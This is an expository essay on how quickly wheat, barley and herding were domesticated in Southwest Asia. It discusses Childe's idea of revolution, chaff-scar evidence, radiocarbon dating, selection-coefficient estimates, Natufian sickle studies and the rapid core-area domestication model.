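# How abrupt the Neolithic agricultural transition was in the archaeological record

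## What counts as farming, and what would make its arrival abrupt

The Neolithic Revolution is the usual name for the change from foraging to farming, which began in several parts of the world after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. Until then everyone lived on wild plants, game and fish, but a growing share of people came to live on crops and herds, and the first cities grew out of farming villages. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe made the name familiar in *Man Makes Himself* (1936). Because he wrote for the general public, his idea of revolutions still influenced historians, especially historians of technology, into the 1990s, according to Greene's *V. Gordon Childe and the vocabulary of revolutionary change*.

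The word suggests speed, but Childe chose it mainly for the consequences. He wanted a test of historical change that owed nothing to the historian's tastes, and he settled on counting people. A revolution, for him, was a change in how people get their living that produces "an upward kink in the population curve". His model was industrial Britain, where by his figures the population rose from 4.2 million in 1570 to only 6.5 million in 1750, and then to 16.3 million by 1801. (The later total seems to include Ireland and the earlier ones do not, so he overdrew the bend, though there was one.)

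No such figures exist for the Neolithic, and Childe argued from indirect signs. Farming hamlets ringed the lake in Egypt's Fayum depression, where few people had lived before. Large stone tombs appeared across Denmark and its neighbours within a few centuries. Archaeologists had found several hundred times as many skeletons in Europe from the New Stone Age as from the far longer Old Stone Age. The skeleton count is weak evidence, since people who bury their dead in cemeteries leave more skeletons to find, whatever the size of their population.

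Childe stated explicitly that the economy changed gradually. Grain and milk began as supplements to game, fish, berries and nuts, and he called the change "not a catastrophe, but a process". Childe (1950) repeated the point in *The Urban Revolution*, describing a revolution as the culmination of a progressive change. His one claim about speed was that human numbers began to climb fast immediately after the revolution. The gradual economic change and the rapid population growth are separate claims, and either could be right without the other.

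Many later writers treated the change as sudden. Childe's direct parallel with the upheaval of industrialisation, which the history site Age of Revolutions (2020) stresses, probably encouraged them. Childe himself could not have established how sudden the change was. He explained that he presented the revolution as a single event because archaeologists of his day could recognise only its result, and he called all dates before 3000 BC guesses.

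### Cultivation, domestication and agriculture

Much of the disagreement about speed comes from using "farming" for three different things. This account follows the distinctions that Fuller, Denham and colleagues draw in *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication*. Cultivation is the activity of preparing ground, sowing or tending plants, whether or not the plants differ from wild ones. Domestication is a heritable change in a plant or animal population that adapts it to human management. Agriculture is an economy in which cultivation or herding supplies most of the food.

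Barley shows how long people could use a cereal before it was domesticated. Wild barley ears shatter, breaking up when ripe and scattering their seed, but people gathered the grain anyway. *When half is more than the whole* reports barley seeds from layers 50,000 to 60,000 years old in Kebara cave in Israel, and large quantities of wheat, barley and oats from around 21,000 BC at Ohalo II, a camp by the Sea of Galilee. None of this required planting. By about 9250 BC, people at Sharara, a half-hectare hamlet in southern Jordan, were managing barley that was still wild, according to *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*. Archaeologists call the planting of such wild plants pre-domestication cultivation.

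The earliest known barley with non-shattering ears, which hold their grain until someone threshes them, comes from Tell Abu Hureyra in Syria, early in the ninth millennium BC. Fixation, the point at which practically every plant carries the trait, came later, and *Barley heads east* puts it at least 10,000 years after the first use of wild barley. Domesticated barley did not always bring agriculture with it. *Barley (Hordeum vulgare) in the Okhotsk culture* describes the crop as part of a hunter-gatherer economy in northern Japan between the fifth and tenth centuries AD.

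Gaps between the start of cultivation and visible domestication arise because planting does not by itself domesticate a plant. A cereal mutant whose ears fail to shatter leaves few offspring in the wild, but people who harvest whole ears collect a disproportionate share of its grain. If they sow the next crop from that harvest, the mutant becomes more common. This selection continues only while people keep sowing what they have reaped. It weakens or disappears if they add seed from wild stands or collect grain in a way that favours plants that shatter. The link between planting and domestication is even weaker in root crops. Yams grow larger in loosened soil without any genetic change, so people could tend some tubers for a very long time before domesticating them in any visible way.

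The gap between having a crop and living on it has a different cause, which is that wild food often remained good enough. Smith (2001), in *Low-Level Food Production*, counted 2,000 to 5,500 years between the first domesticates and agriculture in Mesoamerica, the Near East and eastern North America. He called the economies in between low-level food production, and argued that they were stable ways of life that should not be treated as unfinished agriculture.

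A serious objection to Smith's picture is that very few recent societies depended on agriculture for between 5 and 45 per cent of their living, according to a sample of 200 that Hunn and Williams took from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a standard compilation of anthropologists' records. Perhaps nobody could stay in that middle range for long. The archaeologist Peter Bellwood compares the adoption of agriculture to Caesar crossing the Rubicon, with no way back. But Denham and Donohue, in *Mapping the Middle Ground between Foragers and Farmers*, found in the same atlas that the gap occurs mostly among the cereal growers and herders of Africa and Eurasia. Cereal growers averaged 78 per cent reliance on farming. People who grew roots and tree crops averaged 64 per cent and varied much more, with many in the wet tropics combining gardens and gathering.

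Denham and Donohue also warn against inferring the deep past from recent societies, which have millennia of history behind them. The warning seems right, and it weakens Bellwood's use of the data more than Smith's. A slow transition would also leave few societies between foraging and farming today, provided enough time had passed for most to end up as one or the other.

Even with full information, the line between foraging and farming is hard to draw. Smith gives the example of the Nuaulu of Seram, in Indonesia, who got 40 per cent of their calories from wild foods, 30 per cent from domesticated crops and 30 per cent from sago palms that they tended but had not obviously changed. If agriculture means getting at least half the diet from domesticates, the Nuaulu qualify only if sago palms count as domesticated. Researchers have put the threshold anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent, and that choice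 alone can move the date of agriculture in a region by centuries.

### What survives in the ground

Archaeobotany is the study of plant remains from archaeological sites. For cereals, it depends heavily on grain and chaff that were accidentally charred, because charred remains do not rot. The chaff is often more useful than the grain because it keeps a scar where the seed unit broke from the ear. The scar is smooth if a wild ear came apart by itself and torn if someone had to break the ear by threshing. Specialists count the two kinds of scar and track their proportion over time.

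The counts can rest on few usable pieces. At Nevali Çori, a village in south-east Turkey dating to about 8550 BC, excavators recovered 26,002 spikelet forks, the small bases that hold the grain in the ear. *Pathways to plant domestication in Southeast Anatolia* reports that when specialists re-examined 7,958 of them, only 355 were undamaged, probably because people had pounded the grain to remove the husks. Of these, 243 were wild in type, 39 were domesticated and 73 were possibly domesticated. The domesticated share was therefore between 11 and 32 per cent, based on less than a twentieth of the pieces examined. Grain size is a second check, since most domesticated seeds grew by 20 to 60 per cent in breadth or thickness, though this happened gradually and varied afterwards.

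Where charred seeds are scarce, as in much of the tropics, archaeobotanists study microscopic remains. Phytoliths are silica bodies that form inside plant tissue and survive after it decays. Larger squash fruits have larger phytoliths in their rinds. Starch grains lodge in the pores of grinding stones and in tartar on human teeth. Fuller and colleagues cite starch from teeth in northern Peru, which shows that people there ate a range of crops by about 6000 BC. These remains can show that a plant was present, and sometimes that it had changed, but it is hard to tell from them how much of it people ate.

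Bone chemistry comes closer to answering that question. Maize has a different ratio of carbon isotopes from most temperate woodland plants, and the difference passes into the bones of people who eat it. In human bones from eastern North America, the ratio shifts sharply between AD 900 and 1100, which most archaeologists accept as the start of maize agriculture there. Smith cautions that nobody can convert the ratio directly into the percentage of maize in the diet. The method also works much less well for wheat and barley, because their isotope ratios resemble those of the wild plants around them.

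Cultivation is the hardest to detect, because a planted wild seed looks like a gathered one. Archaeologists infer it from ditches and planting mounds, from the weeds that grow in tilled soil, or from large quantities of grain. These inferences are more open to dispute than the torn scars that identify domesticated cereals.

The dates come from radiocarbon measurements. Living things take in carbon, a tiny fraction of which is radioactive carbon-14. When they die, they stop taking it in, and half of the remaining carbon-14 decays about every 5,730 years. If a fraction *F* of the original carbon-14 is left, the age is 5,730 × log₂(1/*F*) years, so a grain that retains a quarter is about 11,500 years old. The proportion of carbon-14 in the air has varied, so laboratories then calibrate the result against tree rings and other independently dated records. At the end of the ice age this correction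 exceeds a thousand years, so uncalibrated dates in older publications can mislead. "Before present" means before 1950, and subtracting 1,950 from a calibrated age gives the year BC.

A seed can slip down a burrow or root channel into a much older layer, and a radiocarbon date on charcoal from that layer will then make the crop look much older than it is. Dating the seed itself avoids this problem. Archaeologists usually have to date starch and phytoliths from the material around them.

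### From the ice age to the first cities

The best-known sequence is from Southwest Asia, where archaeologists divide the early villages into the Pre-Pottery Neolithic A (PPNA) and the Pre-Pottery Neolithic B (PPNB). *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* places the first unequivocal evidence of farming in the early and middle PPNB. Most of the other dates below come from Fuller and colleagues, but the date for squash comes from Smith and the date for cities from Childe.

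| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 21,000 BC | Foragers at Ohalo II gather wild cereals |
| By 11,500 BC | Natufian foragers in the Levant live in settled or nearly settled camps |
| 9700 to 8700 BC | PPNA: villages in Southwest Asia; cereals still largely wild |
| 8700 to 7000 BC | PPNB: domesticated cereals |
| By 8000 BC | Domesticated squash in southern Mexico |
| By 6750 BC | Domesticated maize in southern Mexico |
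| By 6000 BC | Millet cultivation in northern China, rice cultivation on the Yangtze |
| 5050 to 4450 BC | Planting mounds in highland New Guinea |
| About 3000 BC | Cities in Mesopotamia and the Indus valley, a state in Egypt |

The cities came more than six thousand years after the first PPNA villages, a longer span than the time from those cities to the present. Childe put a typical Neolithic village in Europe at 200 to 400 people and a Sumerian city at 7,000 to 20,000.

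### Four measures and a choice of clock

"How abrupt was it?" has no single answer until one says what changed and between which two moments. Four measures recur in what follows:

- How long crops took to become domesticated, from the first planting of the wild form to fixation. The end is fairly easy to see in the scars. The start is the hard part.
- How long people took to go from the first domesticated crop to dependence on crops for most of their food. *From Foraging to Farming (2004)* treats this as the question that counts, on the ground that inventing agriculture was no dramatic technical advance and fitted well enough with a nomadic life.
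- How long farming took to spread from where it began. The answer depends on scale, since immigrants could bring farming to a valley within a lifetime while the continent took millennia.
- How much population growth changed. This one compares two rates. A population growing at a steady rate *r* per year has a doubling time of ln 2/*r*, so growth of 0.1 per cent a year doubles it in about 700 years and growth of 0.01 per cent in about 7,000. For prehistory the usual proxy is summed radiocarbon dates, the number of dated finds per period.

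The transition can be abrupt by one measure and gradual by another. A cereal might take two or three thousand years to lose its shattering ears while the villages that grew it multiplied quickly, or people might domesticate a crop quickly but take much longer to depend on it.

Whether a change counts as abrupt also depends on what its duration is compared with. Three thousand years is more than a hundred human generations, and people living through such a change may not have noticed it. For barley, which is an annual, it is three thousand generations, enough for even modest selection to change the plant. It is also about a quarter of the time since the ice age, and about 1 per cent of the roughly 300,000 years that our species has existed. Childe made the comparison with all of human history when he remarked that people had begun to control nature only in the last twentieth of it. For population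 growth, the natural comparison is with the previous doubling time. If human numbers had been doubling every 7,000 years, a shift to faster growth that took 3,000 years was quick by that standard, because it took less than half of one doubling time.

The growth measure is the one that interests people who forecast the effects of AI. Farming and industry are the two usual candidates for a lasting jump in the growth rate of the human population or economy, and the economist Robin Hanson has built a model of history around such jumps. Forecasters reason that if growth has jumped before, AI could make it jump again, and that the earlier jumps might indicate how fast an AI takeoff, the passage from modest to transformative effects, would be. This argument depends on growth rates, so learning whether wheat took a century or three thousand years to domesticate would not settle it.

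## Wheat and barley in Southwest Asia: how long domestication took

Until about twenty years ago, specialists expected wild wheat and barley to have become domesticated within a century or so of the first planting. This expectation came largely from experiments that the archaeobotanist Gordon Hillman and M. S. Davies published in 1990. They tested methods early cultivators might have used on wild barley and the wild forms of einkorn and emmer, two of the earliest domesticated wheats, and measured how strongly each method favoured non-shattering ears. They then used the measurements to model a wild crop containing a few non-shattering mutants. In the model, the crop could become completely domesticated within 200 years, and perhaps in only 20 to 30, without anyone choosing seed on purpose.

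The result depended on how people harvested. They had to harvest when the crop was partly or nearly ripe, so that some of the wild ears had already dropped their grain. They also had to take the whole ear, for example by uprooting the plants or cutting them with a sickle (Maeda, Lucas and colleagues 2016, *Narrowing the harvest*). In some cases they may have had to keep moving to fresh ground, presumably because grain shed on an old plot sprouts there the next season. Hillman and Davies also allowed for a delay at the start, since an early crop might have contained no suitable mutants. Their 20 to 30 years is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how long domestication took. If domestication had usually been that fast, excavators would almost never find a half-domesticated crop, because radiocarbon rarely dates a layer to within thirty years.

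### What the chaff showed

Half-domesticated crops turned out to be common. From 2006, Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox used the scars on charred chaff to track the change in wheat and barley. In *Long and attenuated*, Fuller (2017) credits them and his own group with showing that non-shattering ears and larger grains both developed gradually, over 2,000 to 4,000 years. Fuller and colleagues estimated that the loss of shattering alone took at least 2,000 to 2,500 years.

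Barley has the fullest record. Allaby, Stevens and colleagues (2017) compiled it in *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication* from across the Fertile Crescent, which runs from the Levant through south-east Turkey to the mountains of western Iran. Before 9500 BC almost all the barley was wild. Between 9000 and 8500 BC the non-shattering share reached 30 per cent at a few sites, and after 7400 BC all the barley at some sites was non-shattering. Other sites changed more slowly. According to *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, non-shattering cereals came to dominate sites across the region only between 7500 and 6300 BC.

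In barley, smooth scars indicate shattering ears and rough scars indicate non-shattering ones. In emmer, the most reliable sign is the angle of the scar seen from the side, which lies flat on a shattering ear and lifts away from the stem on a non-shattering one. About 10 per cent of the scars in modern wild barley are rough, so a village where 5 or 10 per cent of the scars are rough may have had no non-shattering mutants at all. This makes the earliest part of domestication practically undetectable.

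Small samples add to the uncertainty. If 3 out of 10 scars are of the domesticated type, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 61 per cent. With 30 out of 100, the range narrows to between 22 and 40 per cent. Allaby and colleagues calculated such ranges for every site. They had only 672 identifiable pieces of emmer and 504 of einkorn, spread over several thousand years.

A bigger difficulty is that archaeologists know of no site where people lived through the whole process. El-Hemmeh in southern Jordan is typical. People lived there from about 9400 to 8700 BC and again from about 7500 to 7000 BC. Their barley and emmer were wild in the first period and domesticated in the second, and whatever happened in the 1,200 years between happened somewhere else. (Grain size does not help to fill the gap, because the wild barley of the first period and the domesticated barley of the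 second had grains of similar size.)

Researchers therefore pool the sites, placing each one on a common timeline and plotting its share of non-shattering scars to see the overall trend. Maeda and colleagues pooled 9,148 ear segments in this way. They had 1,556 calibrated radiocarbon dates for 181 sites or phases of sites, including those where they studied only stone tools. To date each of these, they added together the probability curves of all its radiocarbon dates and took the median. Another 119 sites or phases had no radiocarbon dates, so they estimated the age from the layers above and below or from the style of the artefacts.

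A pooled trend may not match what happened in any one field. The wheat and barley sites are spread over about 3.5 million square kilometres. If non-shattering barley had evolved quickly in one valley and then replaced the wild crop village by village, the regional average would still have risen slowly. *When half is more than the whole* warns against interpreting the proportions too simply, and some botanists still argue that people domesticated the crops rapidly through deliberate selection.

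The mixed sites count somewhat against quick replacement, which should have left most villages with crops that were nearly all wild or nearly all domesticated. They do not rule it out, because villagers who gathered wild barley near their fields would leave the same mixture in their hearths. Allaby and colleagues also point to a rice-growing village in China where the domesticated share rose gradually within 300 to 400 years of continuous occupation. This is better evidence, but it concerns a different crop and region.

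### How weak the selection was

Archaeologists can convert these durations into a selection coefficient, *s*, the proportional reproductive advantage of one variant over another per generation. The calculation is easy for wheat and barley because they mostly pollinate themselves. Their offspring closely resemble the single parent, so shattering and non-shattering plants behave almost like two separate stocks competing for a share of the stored seed.

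Suppose that for every grain a non-shattering plant contributes to the next sowing, a shattering plant contributes 1 − *s*. Each harvest then multiplies the odds of the non-shattering type (its share divided by the share of the other type) by 1/(1 − *s*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds rise by −ln(1 − *s*) per harvest. When 1 per cent of the crop is non-shattering the log-odds are −4.6, and when 99 per cent is non-shattering they are +4.6. The crop has to climb 9.2 units between those two points, and the number of harvests it needs is

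*n* = 9.2 / −ln(1 − *s*).

A crop that starts with one mutant in 100,000 plants has further to go, about 16.1 units.

| Selection coefficient | Harvests from 1% to 99% | Harvests from 1 in 100,000 to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 180 | 310 |
| 0.003 | 3,060 | 5,360 |
| 0.001 | 9,190 | 16,100 |

If non-shattering plants start at 1 per cent, Hillman and Davies's range corresponds to selection coefficients from about 0.3 down to a little under 0.05. The barley counts imply far weaker selection. They rise from 30 per cent in about 8750 BC to 99 per cent in 7400 BC, which is 5.4 units in 1,350 harvests, or 0.004 per harvest. (Thirty per cent was the top of the range at the earlier date, and starting from 10 per cent gives 0.005.) With a coefficient of 0.004, a shattering plant puts 996 grains into the seed store for every 1,000 from a non-shattering one, too small a difference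 for a farmer to notice.

### Selection changed over time

An average like this assumes that people farmed the same way for two thousand years. Earlier studies made this assumption by fitting a straight line through the pooled data. Allaby and colleagues instead estimated *s* separately for each step between one site and another.

They first converted the share of non-shattering scars at each site into the frequency of the gene behind the trait. The gene is recessive, so the trait appears only in plants with two copies. If *q* is the gene's frequency and *p* = 1 − *q*, the share of non-shattering plants is *q*² + *pqF*, where *F* measures how far self-pollination has reduced the number of plants with one copy of each kind. They assumed 98 per cent self-pollination, which makes *F* about 0.96 and the share of non-shattering plants almost equal to *q*. For each pair of sites, a program then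 started from the frequency at the older site, simulated one generation a year, and searched for the value of *s* that produced the younger site's frequency by that site's date.

Most of these villages had no connection to one another, so the team still had to decide which sites to pair. It scored every possible link by how fast the crop would have had to travel and how strong selection would have had to be. It then kept the links that required the slowest travel and the weakest selection, and joined them into "selection chains".

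In barley, the selection coefficient (*s*) rose from below 0.002 early in the ninth millennium BC to above 0.003 late in it, with values above 0.005 in the northern Levant. It fell again from the later eighth millennium. In einkorn, *s* was about 0.001 until 8250 BC and about 0.003 after 8000 BC. In emmer, for which there are fewer data, it was about 0.001 at 8000 BC and perhaps more than 0.004 in the seventh millennium. For the Near Eastern cereals as a whole, Allaby and colleagues place the strongest selection between 8500 and 7500 BC. That puts the fastest part of domestication in the PPNB, a thousand years or more after the first villages of the PPNA.

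Readers should be cautious about the estimates of selection strength, because the method favors links with weak selection and will therefore tend to produce low values. This bias probably makes little difference to the order of magnitude, since the simple sum for barley doesn't use the chains and gives nearly the same answer.

Published estimates of *s* disagree by much more than this. In 2014, Fuller and colleagues, a group that included several of the same researchers, gave values of about 0.1 for einkorn and barley and 0.0007 for emmer. A crop would go from 1 to 99 per cent in fewer than 90 harvests at 0.1, and in about 13,000 at 0.0007. Neither rate fits a change that took 2,000 to 4,000 years, at least if selection was steady. Fuller and colleagues suspected that their slow rate for emmer reflected a small sample. Allaby and colleagues acknowledge that their results contrast with the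 2014 figures and agree with an older, lower set. The lower values for barley and einkorn are preferable simply because they are compatible with the dates.

Allaby and colleagues also used the average selection coefficient for the earliest steps to calculate when the non-shattering gene would have had a frequency of 1 in 100,000, roughly that of a single new mutation in a breeding population of 50,000 plants. For barley in the northern Levant, the date was between about 10,700 and 10,400 BC. For the southern Levant, it averaged about 20,000 BC, near the height of the last ice age.

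These early dates are extrapolations that depend heavily on the assumed value of *s*. The climb from 1 in 100,000 to 1 per cent takes 2,300 harvests if *s* is 0.003 and 6,900 if it is 0.001, which moves the starting date by thousands of years. For einkorn, the estimate also depends on which sites are used. Extrapolating from Tell Qaramel in Syria, where about 22 per cent of the scars are non-shattering at a nominal date before 10,000 BC, gives a start around 30,000 BC, while later sites give one between about 14,000 and 10,000 BC. Qaramel's dates could be a thousand years too old, and einkorn from two later villages where people apparently did cultivate, Jerf el Ahmar and Dja'de, is entirely wild. Wild barley also has some rough scars naturally. If those at the earliest barley sites came from ordinary wild plants, there was no rising curve to extend backwards.

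Allaby and colleagues say the cause of any ice-age selection is speculative, and suggest that it may have involved gathering without cultivation. Their dates show how long very weak selection could have been acting, but are not evidence that anyone was sowing cereals in 20,000 BC.

### Why it took so long

The field experiments showed that wild cereals could change quickly, so the delay must be due mostly to what people did with them. The simplest suggestion is that people harvested the cereals before they ripened. An unripe wild ear still holds all its grain, so a non-shattering mutant would have had no advantage. People who had seen ripe wild barley drop its grain had a good reason to harvest early.

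Stone tools support this explanation. Cutting cereals leaves a gloss on flint blades, and its texture varies with the ripeness of the stems. *Sickle gloss texture analysis elucidates long term change* examines blades from the Levant dating from 12,800 to 7000 BC and finds a shift from harvesting unripe cereals to semi-ripe and finally ripe ones. Selection should have strengthened as harvesting shifted, which is roughly what the scars indicate. The direction of cause is less certain, because farmers can wait for the crop to ripen without losing much grain once most of it no longer shatters. Later harvesting may therefore have been partly a result of domestication.

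Sickles alone do not explain the timing. People in Southwest Asia used them for millennia before the earliest accepted evidence of cultivation. Maeda and colleagues found that sickles in the Levant became more common as cereals made up more of the plant remains, but that non-shattering ears increased later. They conclude that sickles did not drive the first stages of domestication. Sickles may have mattered more in later stages. Allaby and colleagues found that selection rose steeply in the northern Levant as newer types of sickle spread, around 8000 BC, but found no such rise in the south.

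Villagers may also have kept restocking from the wild. If they replaced a fraction *m* of their seed each year with wild grain, the share of non-shattering plants, while still rare, would change each year by a factor of (1 − *m*)/(1 − *s*), so it would increase only if *m* were smaller than *s*. Replacing 30 per cent of the seed would cancel a selection coefficient of 0.3. But steady restocking would have to match selection almost exactly to leave a net advantage of 0.003, and it seems unlikely to have done so for two thousand years. Irregular setbacks seem more likely. Non-shattering plants would become more common over a run of ordinary years and rarer after a failed harvest, when people ate their seed and gathered more from the hills.

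Fuller and colleagues found that einkorn grain size increased ten times faster on Cyprus than on the mainland, at 0.06 haldanes compared with 0.006. A haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation. They suggest that the island crop changed faster because the sea cut it off from wild einkorn, or because it descended from a small number of introduced plants. The difference is what one would expect if contact with wild plants slowed change in the mainland crop, but because it concerns grain size, it is only indirect evidence about shattering.

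Fallow could have had a similar effect. A resting field reseeds itself from fallen grain, and shattering plants drop the most. If farmers later sowed seed from the plants that grew there, they undid some of the earlier selection. Allaby and colleagues consider it plausible that fallow, changing harvest methods and wild seed together kept crops partly domesticated for long periods. However, they looked for reversals in barley and emmer and found none that fitted the data better than a continuous rise. The data are too coarse to show reversals that lasted only a few decades.

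They also give a genetic reason why domestication was slow. It probably changed dozens of genes. A population can replace only so many of its plants in each generation, so the more traits are under selection at once, the weaker the selection on each has to be. They report that their values of *s* agree well with calculations of this limit.

Emmer had an extra obstacle to losing its shattering ear. It has two sets of chromosomes, called A and B, from different ancestral grasses, and each set has its own copy of *Btr1*, a gene that makes the ear shatter. A plant with one broken copy still sheds at least some of its grain, so the full advantage comes only when both copies are broken. If one plant in 100,000 carried each mutation, one in ten billion would carry both by chance.

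Lev-Mirom, Ashkenazy and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient grains illuminate the mosaic origin of domesticated wheat*, studied DNA from wheat grains 3,000 to 6,000 years old from the southern Levant. They conclude that the A mutation probably arose in a northern wild population and the B mutation in a southern one. At least twice, crosses between the two populations then produced wheat with both mutations. More than one mutation has disabled the A copy of the gene. *A pangenome of tetraploid wheat reveals the genetic architecture underlying domestication* describes Persian wheats that lack the usual deletion of two DNA letters and instead have an insertion of more than 5,000 letters in the gene.

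The need for two mutations may have delayed emmer's domestication, but it cannot be the general explanation, because einkorn and barley have only one set of these genes and also took thousands of years. Mutants do not seem to have been scarce in barley, since *A haplotype-based evolutionary history of barley domestication* finds that barley lost shattering through several independent mutations. The 2025 paper also places the origin of the founding domesticated population within a prolonged period of pre-domestication cultivation. Of the proposed causes, green harvesting and mixing with wild plants have the most evidence.

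### Cutting wild cereals before anyone farmed

People harvested wild wheat and barley long before domesticating them. Archaeologists have identified five flint blades with cereal gloss from Ohalo II, a camp dating to about 21,000 BC. *Composite sickles and cereal harvesting methods* describes some as hand-held knives and others as inserts for a handle. The wear shows that people used the blades little and cut wild cereals while they were still partly green, shortly before the ears would have shattered. The paper also cites evidence that the inhabitants cultivated cereals, but Allaby and colleagues think any cultivation there probably did not lead to the later crops.

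Sickle blades came into regular use among the Natufians, foragers who lived in the Levant between about 13,000 and 10,000 BC. The University of Haifa's *The Natufians Developed a Sophisticated Harvesting Technique for Wild Cereals* (2026) describes a study led by Iris Groman-Yaroslavski of 158 blades, 90 from a terrace outside el-Wad Cave on Mount Carmel and 68 from Salibiya I in the Jordan Valley. The team made 22 replica sickles, used them to harvest wild cereals at different stages of ripeness, and compared the wear under a microscope.

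All 158 blades had marks that matched cereal harvesting. At el-Wad, about half the blades had cut half-ripe plants and half had cut riper ones. At Salibiya I, about 65 per cent had cut riper plants and 32 per cent had cut half-ripe ones. The team infers that the harvest began early and lasted several weeks.

Groman-Yaroslavski goes further and regards this as an early form of cultivation. She argues that cutting cereals before they shed leaves less seed in the ground, so people who wanted the same yield the next year had to save some grain and sow it. This is a reasonable inference about what people needed to do, but wear on a blade can show how ripe a plant was but not whether someone had planted it. Her view is also hard to reconcile with the appearance of domesticated cereals some 4,500 years after the earliest of these harvests. If people had regularly resown grain that they cut nearly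 ripe, even a selection coefficient of 0.003 would have taken the crop from 1 to 99 per cent non-shattering in about 3,000 years. So either the Natufians seldom sowed, or they kept replacing their seed from wild stands.

A second 2026 study, *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* by Abdo, Palomo Pérez and colleagues, gives a more modest picture. The team analysed 12 glossed blades from a Natufian site of about 12,000 BC. Five had been used mainly to cut wild cereals, one to cut reeds or grasses, and six for a mixture. Three of the cereal blades had been used for more than 20 hours, but sickle blades made up only about 1 per cent of the retouched tools at the site. The team thinks cereals were most likely an important food that people usually collected without sickles. If Natufians elsewhere also beat or plucked most of their grain, their harvesting did little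 to select for plants that held on to it.

Abdo and colleagues see no sign of cultivation among the Natufians, but their test could not have detected it. They compared the blades only with replicas that had cut reeds, grass or wild cereals in natural stands. They left out cultivated cereals because they saw no reason in other evidence to expect them. The charred grain from other Natufian sites, which is wild in form, is stronger evidence against cultivation.

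Harvesting with sickles also did not always lead to local domestication. The Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *New Discovery of Wild Cereal Foraging* (2025) reports that people in southern Uzbekistan were cutting wild barley with sickle blades by about 7200 BC. By then, some villages in the Fertile Crescent, far to the west, were growing barley that no longer shattered at all.

### Herding began separately

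People domesticated animals on a different timetable from crops. The usual view is that cultivation came first and tied people to one place, and herding came later. The best long sequence for testing this comes from Abu Hureyra on the Euphrates, which archaeologists excavated in 1972 and 1973 before a new reservoir flooded it. Smith, Oechsner and colleagues (2022), in *Epipalaeolithic animal tending to Neolithic herding at Abu Hureyra, Syria (12,800–7,800 calBP)*, searched the stored soil samples for dung.

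The team searched for spherulites, tiny balls of calcium carbonate that form in the gut, mostly in grazing animals such as sheep, goats, cattle and gazelle. Spherulites survive for thousands of years in the right soil, and a small share of them darken if the dung burns at 500 to 700°C. Because modern flocks wander over ancient sites, the team measured samples that visibly contained fresh dung and used them to set a threshold for contamination. They rejected 9 of their 43 samples using this threshold.

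The oldest huts, from about 11,350 to 10,850 BC, had hardly any spherulites. In the next phase, from about 10,850 to 10,350 BC, a firepit contained darkened spherulites, and dung was concentrated just outside the dwelling. The bones from that phase include a rising share of wild sheep and cattle and less small game. Smith and colleagues suggest that the inhabitants, who were still hunter-gatherers, kept a few live animals, possibly wild sheep, next to their huts.

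If they are right, people at Abu Hureyra were tending animals at least 650 years before the first PPNA villages. The evidence is suggestive at best. Gazelle also produce spherulites, and gazelle bones dominate the site in this period. Naomi Miller had earlier proposed that people there collected gazelle droppings for fuel, although the excavation's own specialists thought the droppings were too scattered to be worth collecting. Burrowing gerbils may also have moved material between layers. Even if people kept captured lambs alive until they needed them, this would not show that they were breeding a flock.

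Firmer signs of animal management come later. At Aşıklı Höyük in central Turkey, dung built up from about 8200 BC where people penned their animals between the houses. At Ganj Dareh in Iran, herders were killing young male goats and sparing the females by about 7950 BC, as people do when they manage a breeding herd. At Abu Hureyra itself, goats appeared suddenly in the period from about 8650 to 7350 BC. The surrounding land is poor terrain for wild goats, so people had probably brought them.

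Even then the villagers still hunted gazelle, although they already grew wheat, rye, barley and lentils. Sheep and goats overtook gazelle only in the phase that began around 7350 BC, about 3,000 years after the phase with the burnt dung ended.

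## The case for rapid domestication, and doubts about early cultivation

Some researchers dispute that wheat and barley took thousands of years to domesticate. In *Breaking Ground* (2022), the archaeologist Avi Gopher, the botanist and archaeologist Simcha Lev-Yadun and the plant geneticist Shahal Abbo argue that people in Southwest Asia domesticated their first crops on purpose, in a single region, within a century or two around 8550 BC. They call this the core-area, one-event model.

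Proponents of rapid domestication think agriculture as a whole arrived more slowly. They treat domestication as a short episode within a much longer change in economy, society and belief, and complain that their opponents measure the longer change and call it domestication.

### One region and one event

The proposed core area is about 300 km across and covers parts of south-east Turkey and northern Syria. It is the only place where the wild ancestors of all eight "founder crops" (einkorn, emmer, barley, lentil, pea, chickpea, bitter vetch and flax) grow together. The ancestor of chickpea grows nowhere else. New building styles, burial customs and ways of making stone blades also spread from this region at the start of the PPNB, and the earliest domesticated cereals appear there before they do further south.

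Gopher and colleagues think the choice of crops shows that early growers knew their plants. Cereals and legumes respond differently to the timing of the rains, so one tends to do well in a year that is bad for the other. Growing chickpea took special skill, because a fungal disease devastates it when farmers grow it densely through the winter. Early growers had to find plants that would flower without a cold spell and sow them in spring.

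Their best argument for speed concerns legumes. If someone sows 100 wild lentil seeds, only about 10 germinate that year. Each plant bears about 10 seeds, so the grower harvests roughly as many seeds as were sown, and nobody would keep doing that for a thousand years. A mutant whose seeds all germinate would return ten seeds for every one sown. If the seeds that fail to sprout are lost to the grower, the ratio of mutant to wild seeds rises tenfold with each harvest, and the mutant goes from 1 in 100,000 to 99 per cent of the crop in seven harvests. The botanist Gideon Ladizinsky concluded that people must have found wild patches already rich in free-germinating lentils before they had any reason to sow them.

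This is a good argument about lentils, though archaeologists cannot check it directly, because they cannot tell whether a charred seed was dormant. It is harder to extend to cereals. *When half is more than the whole*, which Abbo and Gopher wrote with the plant scientist Zvi Peleg, argues that if legumes changed quickly, there is no reason to assume that cereals changed slowly. But the lentil argument depends on wild lentils not being worth growing. Wild wheat and barley have no barrier that severe, so people could have grown them in their wild form for a long time.

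For cereals, the case rests mainly on the argument that farmers could have noticed non-shattering plants and would have wanted them. Wheat and barley mostly fertilise themselves, so a farmer who selected these plants could keep the strain fairly pure even with wild stands nearby. In threshing experiments, non-shattering emmer took about 30 per cent less time to process than wild emmer. Gopher and colleagues find it implausible that people who knew their plants so well would have missed this advantage for two thousand years.

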